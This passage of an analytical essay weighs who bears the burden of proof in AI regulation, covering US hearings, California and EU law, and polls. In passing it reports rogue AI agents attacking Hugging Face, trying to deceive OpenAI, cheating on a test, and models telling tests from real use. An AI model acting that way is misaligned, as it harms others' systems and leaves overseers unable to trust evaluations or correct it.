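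In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz recalls that all four witnesses thought a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous. They were more open to lighter measures. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked, "just yes or no", whether the country needed standards from NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards, three of the four said yes, and Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

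Much depends on the word "need" in Altman's reply. Whately thought the defenders of a restriction must show that it is necessary, not merely helpful. But NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so they restrict nobody and shouldn't have to pass that test. Cruz would have disagreed, because on his view a government needs a good reason even to give advice. He called government guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, and thought even a testing regime was unnecessary at best.

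### Vance and the Trojan horse

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" and that it seemed like a Trojan horse. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he didn't say what he thought the companies hoped to gain. Durbin had found such requests remarkable in 2023, but they made Vance suspicious.

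Under the claimant rule, Vance should have backed up his suggestion that the companies had a hidden purpose. Hawley later named a possible purpose when he complained that they wanted to be exempt from antitrust law and to write the regulations themselves. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules without them, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

Vance made a better argument on the *All-In* podcast. He said that everyone he knew thought Amodei was sincere. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he wanted the companies to build defences and give them to the businesses asking for them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes that their own next model will probably kill people. It is weaker against Amodei, who thinks careful companies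 can make the risk very small and wants rules that would also bind his competitors, since they could carry on if Anthropic stopped alone.

Vance's rule also leaves each company to judge whether what it is building is dangerous. A company that misjudges its own model doesn't have to produce anything for outsiders to check, and no outsider has the power to stop it.

He still wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and thought Congress and the White House should agree on an approach. President Trump was more dismissive. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for hyping things that wouldn't happen. His claim that they wouldn't happen is also a prediction that needs support.

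On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". The commitments include controls and audits, so the companies nominally accepted a burden of proof. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them risks only its reputation. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that investors and founders at a San Francisco technology conference the following month were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

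### "If you break it, you pay for it"

The day after the executives signed, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents, which Altman had declined to attend. The main example was the attack on Hugging Face, and Hawley wanted developers to be liable for such damage. "Why shouldn't we just say it's a standard doctrine of American law?" he asked, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He put the doctrine in layman's terms as "if you break it, you pay for it". With his question, Hawley put the burden of proof on opponents of regulation, whereas Cruz had put it on supporters.

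LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley told the hearing he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction. He based his argument for liability on attacks that had already happened, so he did not need to persuade anyone about superintelligence.

The bill he planned with Senator Chris Murphy is milder than his slogan. It would make companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). To prove recklessness, a victim normally has to show that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it, which is harder than showing that it was careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. The victim would then have to prove the harm and its cause, but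 not that anyone was at fault. This is closer to "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to provide when nobody told the agents to attack.

Other witnesses and senators worried about missing evidence. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, pointed out that companies may never report many incidents publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and in his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he complains that METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI. If Kim and Kokotajlo are right, a low count of known incidents is poor evidence of safety, because its value depends on how hard anyone has looked, as with Walton's suspected spy.

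Kokotajlo also doubted that tests could supply the missing evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He said that as AIs get better at recognising when they are being tested, their behaviour in tests "will soon provide almost no evidence" about what they would do in new situations. This would be a problem for another of Hawley's bills, written with Blumenthal, that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, because a dangerous model could pass.

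Kokotajlo recommended that companies disclose much more, including their incident logs. He also recommended that the government redirect computing power away from automating AI research, and suggested 10 percent as an example. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for this work. The second recommendation needs a much stronger case because it limits what companies may do. In his testimony, he gave reasons to fear automated research but didn't estimate how much the limit would reduce the danger.

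Several senators answered such proposals by pointing to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked why a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy". Both senators were predicting Chinese policy, so a senator who rejects a safeguard because of China has a forecast to defend, as the safeguard's supporters do.

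Members of the House had proposed a different rule in July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Officials would have to act first, so a model would keep running while they were unsure about it.

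### Four sets of duties

California and the European Union have written much more detailed rules. This table lists the main duties in each. SB 1047, a California bill, never became law.

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | That it has a safety protocol and has taken reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" | Outside auditors and the attorney general | Before training, before release and every year | The attorney general can sue, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation |
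| SB 53 (2025) | That it has a published safety framework and follows it | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | By release, and continuously afterwards | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | That the system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy | Usually itself, sometimes an outside body; regulators can inspect the file | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Regulators can order it off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
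| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | That it has tested the model and reduced the risks | The European Commission | Before release and throughout the model's life | The Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose fines of the same size |

None of these rules requires an official's approval before release, as drug law does. They differ in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

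### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

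The developer made that judgement. If the attorney general disagreed, he would have had to sue and prove that the company had broken the law. The bill therefore gave developers a burden of production and left most of the burden of persuasion with the state. In August 2024, legislators also weakened the standard. Earlier versions had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause critical harm, but the final version required "reasonable care", the test used in negligence cases. A careful company could meet that test even if it couldn't provide reasonable assurance.

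Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

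Newsom therefore expected the bill's supporters to show that a model's size was a good guide to its danger. This was reasonable, since the whole bill depended on that assumption. But his first objection, that the bill covered too little, supports passing a broader law, not leaving the largest models uncovered in the meantime. Like many skeptics, he accepted the danger but still made supporters prove that they had found the right remedy.

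### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, and he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, that September. The law has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

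SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published safety framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the company's models to be safe. A weak framework is therefore easier to comply with than a strict one, though critics can at least compare the two. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes it harder for a company to withhold damaging evidence.

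Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents did try to deceive OpenAI, and the test they were taking was about hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. But a company could argue that cheating on a test doesn't show any greater risk of catastrophe. Kim's worry about unreported incidents therefore applies even where the law requires reports.

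### The EU AI Act

The strictest pre-sale duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself. The Act presumes that a provider has complied if it follows official technical standards. This resembles the system Dean Ball described for aircraft.

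These duties haven't started, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They have little to do with human extinction. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to prepare more paperwork before selling it than the developer of a far more capable general-purpose model, unless that model falls into a special category.

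That category is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission and may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the Commission isn't convinced, the developer keeps the extra duties, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion on whether its model needs them.

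The Act is less clear about who must prove that the care was adequate. A developer can rely on a code of practice, which experts drafted for the Commission, or show that it complies in another way. It doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. But the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a recall, and it has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A developer with inconclusive results can therefore release its model, but may have to withdraw it later.

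### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California's Evidence Code assigns the burden of proof, so the two sides cannot argue about who should carry it in general, as senators and debaters can. Under the code, a judge enforces the claimant rule, which requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, normally by a preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence on an essential part of the state's claim is evenly balanced, OpenAI wins on that claim.

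The state has to prove claims about one company and one attack, not that AI threatens humanity, and it can use discovery to demand OpenAI's internal records. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a narrower suit in September under California's computer-access law. Liu explains that the group is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

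As in patent disputes, courts sometimes shift the burden to the side that holds the evidence. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker was hurt while operating a loader. The California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer knows far more about the design. Hawley would apply product law to AI agents, although courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. If they agreed with him, a developer could have to justify its design in court even if Congress didn't create a regulator.

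### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's wish for an empirical analysis is part of a wider dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide AI policy. Narayanan and several of the experts who advised Newsom co-wrote it. A law that responds to a demonstrated risk is more likely to reduce that risk, and its effects are easier to judge afterwards. Without evidence of risk to guide it, a legislature may focus on whichever danger is described most compellingly.

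Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favours inaction. They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence about AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and new kinds of danger have no record. A legislator who waits for proof will tend to act on familiar, measurable harms and neglect the rest.

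Their strongest point is that the companies hold much of the evidence. If a government won't act until someone demonstrates a risk, developers have a reason not to look for problems and not to disclose the ones they find. The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is weaker. Those dangers turned out to be real, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence is justified. Andreessen's list has the opposite fault because it includes only false alarms.

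The two papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to produce evidence, through testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues list 15 similar goals, and say that evidence-based policy should begin with rules that help people find and study the risks. The two groups differ on how to treat restrictions in the meantime. Casper and colleagues worry more that a government will wait too long, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that it will act on poor evidence.

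### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm before the government is ready. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, but it describes why the evidence is slow to arrive. For example, good results in tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

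The risk of waiting for more evidence depends partly on how long a rule takes to come into force. If convincing evidence of a danger appears two years before the danger itself, a rule that takes three months would arrive in time, but one that takes three years would not. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's first duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years later. A legislature that acts slowly therefore has to decide earlier, and with less evidence, than one that can act quickly.

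The dilemma is also less severe for cheap measures such as accident reports, from which a government may learn whether it needs a ban.

### Duties to disclose

A disclosure duty gives developers the burden of production, meaning they must supply evidence, but it does not forbid them to build or release anything. Safety advocates no longer have to find evidence that only developers have, though they still have to persuade legislators that the evidence justifies a restriction.

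In theory, companies might disclose without a legal duty. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers will reveal even fairly bad news if buyers are suspicious of silence. Suppose five developers had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 serious incidents last year. Each can prove its own number, and officials know the five numbers but not which developer has which. If officials assume that a silent developer had the average of 20 incidents, the developers with 0 and 10 gain by publishing. The average among the other three is then 30, so the one with 20 publishes too. That raises the average to 35, so the one with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 40 stays silent, and officials can infer its number.

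The reasoning fails if a developer might not know its own number, because officials then can't tell whether it is hiding something or never checked, and the developer may be better off not checking. A disclosure law therefore works best if companies also have to investigate, as in the EU, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them. The law also needs someone who can verify the answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, asked senators at Hawley's hearing to require companies to give independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development.

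Many people on both sides accept some duty to disclose. Ball and Kokotajlo have jointly argued for such a duty, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and at Hawley's hearing Republican senator Ashley Moody asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. Cruz, however, objects even to guidance, and other skeptics worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or that an office set up to collect reports will eventually require licenses. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want far more than disclosure, because a company could publish everything it knows about a dangerous system and still be free to build it.

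## Which framings move audiences?

No law assigns the burden of proof in a public debate, so listeners have to work out for themselves which speaker has more to prove. Psychologists have studied how people do this in everyday disputes, and pollsters have asked the public about rules that would put the burden on AI companies. Most research on persuasion about AI measures how dangerous people think AI is rather than who they think has the burden of proof.

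### Whoever speaks first

Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, gave 48 people nine short written arguments in which two speakers took turns. In one, Ted says abortions should be legal, Ron says they should not, and each then gives two reasons. Other participants read the same claims with Ron going first. The psychologists asked which speaker had "got more to do" to prove himself correct.

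Participants chose the first speaker in 58 percent of the arguments. Each argument appeared in both orders, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if order made no difference. The effect is statistically reliable (*t*(47) = 3.28, about half a standard deviation) but small in practice. Over nine arguments, a typical participant picked the first speaker about 5.2 times instead of 4.5. Differences in the strength of the claims don't explain the effect, because people who read the claims in isolation rated the two speakers' claims about equally convincing.

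The claimant rule would give Ted and Ron each a burden because both assert something, but the one who started got more of it. People also seem to rate opening claims lower when they are discussed. On a seven-point scale, the claims averaged 3.09 in isolation, 2.67 in a two-sided argument, and 2.50 when a single speaker made the claim and then supported it.

In experiments reported in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, Bailenson and Rips (1996) found that speakers who finished with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" sometimes had a lighter burden of proof. Andreessen issues much the same challenge when he asks advocates for their testable hypothesis. It can be awkward for an opponent, because listeners who expect an advocate to lead with the best evidence may take a weak answer to mean there is nothing better.

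In formal debates the side proposing the motion usually speaks first, as Bengio did in Toronto, so advocates may start with a slight handicap when the motion is that AI is dangerous. But a debate gives listeners far more to go on than six written lines. Bailenson and Rips also asked which speaker had more work to do. They didn't ask who should win if neither did it, which a burden of proof is supposed to determine.

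Sagan's rule implies that "AI will kill everyone" should carry a heavier burden of proof than "AI might be dangerous". The two psychologists' experiments provide less evidence about this, because they varied the order of the claims and not their boldness. The psychologists also checked whether speakers with more convincing claims had less left to prove. The correlations ran in that direction, but they were not statistically significant in two-sided arguments.

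The best evidence on the effect of the status quo comes from research on choices. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When participants had to opt in, 42 percent agreed, compared with 82 percent when they were donors unless they opted out and 79 percent when there was no default. A default can therefore change what people do even when nobody has argued for it. Voters may be similarly reluctant to depart from whatever rule on AI they are told is already in place, but deciding whether to be an organ donor is not much like judging a public dispute.

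### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

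In two surveys, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

The less people had previously heard about the subject, the more they moved:

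| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The experts' decline comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the rest is clearer, and is what we would expect if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and everyone else had already taken them into account. The groups' estimates were similar before the event, so the newcomers' estimates didn't simply have more room to move.

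Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upward as if upward and downward moves were equally common. That makes chance a poor explanation. But the survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people who seemed to accept them, or of guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the problem of people trying to please the organisers. An audience that heard a talk on another subject, or a skeptic's talk on the same one, would have provided a comparison.

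Forty audience members answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because some were unimpressed and went home. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study themselves, though they acknowledge most of these limits.

Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may be right, but a one-sided sales pitch could also make people more confident in a conclusion they had just adopted.

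The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate was about 50 percent before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent. Under the threshold formula, someone who already puts the danger at 50 percent should support any restriction that is reasonably effective and not too costly, so raising the estimate to 57 percent would seldom change the decision. The survey shows that an advocate can raise the estimates of a sympathetic audience, but it had no question about who should bear the burden of proof.

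### Extinction stories and present harms

Mitchell and the Noema essay both argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

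The headline experiment is much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, because the researchers assigned the headlines and could compare the groups. It weakens the claim that the public can only worry so much about AI. It doesn't rule out a narrower version of the distraction argument, that a legislature has limited time even if its voters can worry about two things at once, because it didn't measure what legislators do.

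It also suggests that advocates needn't choose between the two messages. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said AI agents acting by themselves. Senator Hawley's argument for liability, which relied on attacks that had already happened, may therefore reach people whom a prediction of extinction would not.

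Advocates can also choose among several arguments that AI could cause human extinction. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, includes the arguments that AI would be like a second, more capable species, that people cannot see how the systems work, and that experts are worried. All ten are reasons to believe in the danger. "Developers should have to prove safety" is not among them, because it is a claim about what to do while people still disagree. Ranking the ten by persuasiveness would therefore help advocates meet the burden of proof, but not shift it.

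### Questions with a default built in

Pollsters have asked about the burden of proof more directly. In September 2025, a polling firm hired by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 American adults whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before a public release. According to the group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 76 percent said yes, 12 percent said no and the rest were unsure.

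The question specifies who must prove safety and when, but not the standard of proof or the cost. Someone who wants a few days of testing and someone who wants a guarantee would both say yes. In the published list, it also follows a question about whether people could use AI to develop biological weapons or blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the earlier one had just reminded them of what could go wrong.

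Another question in the same survey did mention a downside. Respondents chose which mattered more, faster progress with less government oversight or greater oversight with slower progress. Greater oversight won by 54 percent to 23, but its support was 22 points below the support for requiring proof. The gap may come from mentioning the downside, or from asking about "government oversight", which some people dislike whatever its purpose.

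A year later, Quinnipiac mentioned a similar drawback and got a much higher figure, with 86 percent supporting a requirement that AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". So hearing about a drawback doesn't necessarily turn people against a safety rule. But it could also matter that Quinnipiac asked whether people supported a rule, while Demand Progress made them choose between two desirable outcomes, and that the attack on Hugging Face happened between the two polls.

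More neutral questions ask only about the pace of AI, without mentioning any rule. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the polling centre AP-NORC in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The centre surveyed 2,140 people in late September from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports an earlier poll, from February, that offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose. Almost the same share, 63 percent, answered "too quickly".

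People can complain that AI development is "too fast" without committing to a remedy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents in one 2023 survey said development was too fast, while 72 percent in another that year preferred to slow it down. The surveys had different respondents, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but a campaigner who could quote either result would have a strong incentive to choose the 72 percent figure.

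The polls are still useful despite differences of this size. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one. In a Pew survey, 37 percent did so, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Polls are therefore much stronger evidence that Americans are wary of AI than of how many support a particular rule.

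### A ban against two rivals

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 63 percent chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, while 17 percent chose no regulation. But when the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety and security standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

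Support for an "until proven safe" rule fell by 42 points because the alternative changed. Respondents who chose the ban in the first question were apparently rejecting an absence of rules, and many of them preferred a milder rule. Most voters favored standards that would require companies to guard against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, over a ban on every more powerful system until somebody proved it safe.

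The institute found a smaller effect with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted a local ban. When the alternative included safeguards, 38 percent wanted the same ban, described in identical words.

Other polls show the same sensitivity to what else is available:

| Poll | Rule | Alternative offered | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
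| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | None; people rated the pause by itself | 64% |
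| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Three others, including slowing down | 30% |

Fewer than half as many people accepted Quinnipiac's "evaluated" standard as accepted "proven", even though "evaluated" is weaker. This is probably because Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47 percent chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

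Skeptics should be as careful with the AI Policy Institute's most lopsided result, in which respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The losing option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI. Dean Ball wouldn't choose that option, because he wants courts to hold developers liable for reckless behaviour. The question didn't include his position, which might also have lost.

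The institute also found that 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent of the sample both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. Those answers don't necessarily conflict, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and the one about control came without an alternative.

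That tendency may also explain why the parties look so united. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart on the demand for demonstrated control, while AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too quickly. Requiring proof may appeal to both parties in a way that complaints about speed do not, or almost everyone may agree with a statement that sounds reasonable. Asking half the sample to agree or disagree with the opposite statement would help distinguish these explanations.

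Two questions in the institute's survey bear on Tegmark's favourite argument. When respondents had to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, 68 percent chose the review. When asked only whether they supported a formal review before release, 65 percent said yes. Mentioning drugs may have raised support slightly, but the three-point difference is within the survey's margin of error, and the questions had different formats.

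### Where the 95 percent came from

Tegmark bases his claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence on a Future of Life Institute poll. The poll asked 2,000 respondents how "superhuman AI" should be developed, not whether they wanted a race, and 5 percent chose "as quickly as possible".

The other 95 percent held very different views. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts respondents into groups, from which one can reconstruct roughly what the figure contains:

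- 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed.
- About 34 percent wanted it only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.
- 16 percent had what the institute calls an ambiguous position.
- About 11 percent favoured developing it through normal business processes.
- The remaining 4 percent or so fit none of these groups.

Someone who wants companies to develop superhuman AI like any other product can hardly be counted as an opponent of a race, since companies normally compete. Public First, a polling company, found that 23 percent of Americans thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. Those people could still dislike a race, so the poll doesn't refute Tegmark outright, but it does show that the 95 percent figure can't be read as the share who oppose building superintelligence.

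According to Hardin, 64 percent of Americans want scientists to agree on safety first, but nearly half of them had said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Those respondents would presumably support the prohibition in the meantime, but no evidence of safety would satisfy them, so they haven't endorsed a burden of proof that a developer could meet. Only about a third of Americans chose the option that matches the Statement on Superintelligence.

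For "expert-level AI", which the institute described as matching skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, 40 percent wanted developers to wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and 17 percent wanted it never to be developed. Total opposition to the more powerful kind of AI was only about seven points higher, but the share saying "never" was nearly double. Many people apparently want more powerful AI to be ruled out, not just held to a higher standard of proof.

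Before they answered, respondents read that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while proponents promise "enormous benefits". The description is fairly balanced, and some explanation was necessary. Public First found that 44 percent of Americans hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. But opinions formed a minute after reading about a subject may not last, and a different description might have produced different ones.

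The survey also let people support several approaches at once. Regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals" and regulating it "like software" were both among the three most popular, though drug makers need approval before they sell a product and software makers mostly don't. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. High support for one default therefore doesn't show that people reject the opposite one.

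Skeptics can also find majority support by asking about China. One example is RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). That finding is compatible with majority support for safety rules unless people have to choose between the two. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that required a choice, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of China.

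### A test of the burden itself

None of these studies compares people told that companies must prove AI safe with people told that critics must prove it dangerous. Speaking first makes a speaker's burden look slightly heavier, and a closing demand for evidence sometimes makes it look lighter. Large majorities accept a requirement to prove safety when asked about it in isolation. The idea that assigning the burden differently would change anyone's position on AI is only an inference from the organ donation experiment and from polls whose results vary with the options offered.

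Two reading experiments provide most of the design for a proper test. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, an older warning focused on other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The last group provides the comparison that the Harvard survey lacked. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's attitudes before and after they read a packet of articles. It included a "Doomsday" packet to check whether one sitting could change anyone's views at all.

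A test of the burden could give everyone the same account of the attack on Hugging Face and of the safeguards OpenAI has added since. One group would read nothing more. The others would each read one further paragraph, saying that companies should have to prove their systems safe, that critics should have to prove them dangerous, or that a leading scientist puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. Everyone would then answer three questions:

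1. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?
2. Which side has more to prove?
3. If experts still disagree after testing a new system, should the company be allowed to release it?

The third question matters most because it covers what should happen when nobody has met the burden of proof. If the paragraph about companies changed answers to the third question but not the first, it would have shifted the default without making people more afraid. If the scientist's estimate had the larger effect on the third question, advocates would do better to argue about the danger than about who has to prove it.

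The study would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when opinion is about evenly divided. Four groups would take about 6,300 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Asking the third question again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. Since advocacy groups paid for several of the polls on this subject, it would also help if an advocate and a skeptic agreed on the wording and published their predictions before seeing any results.

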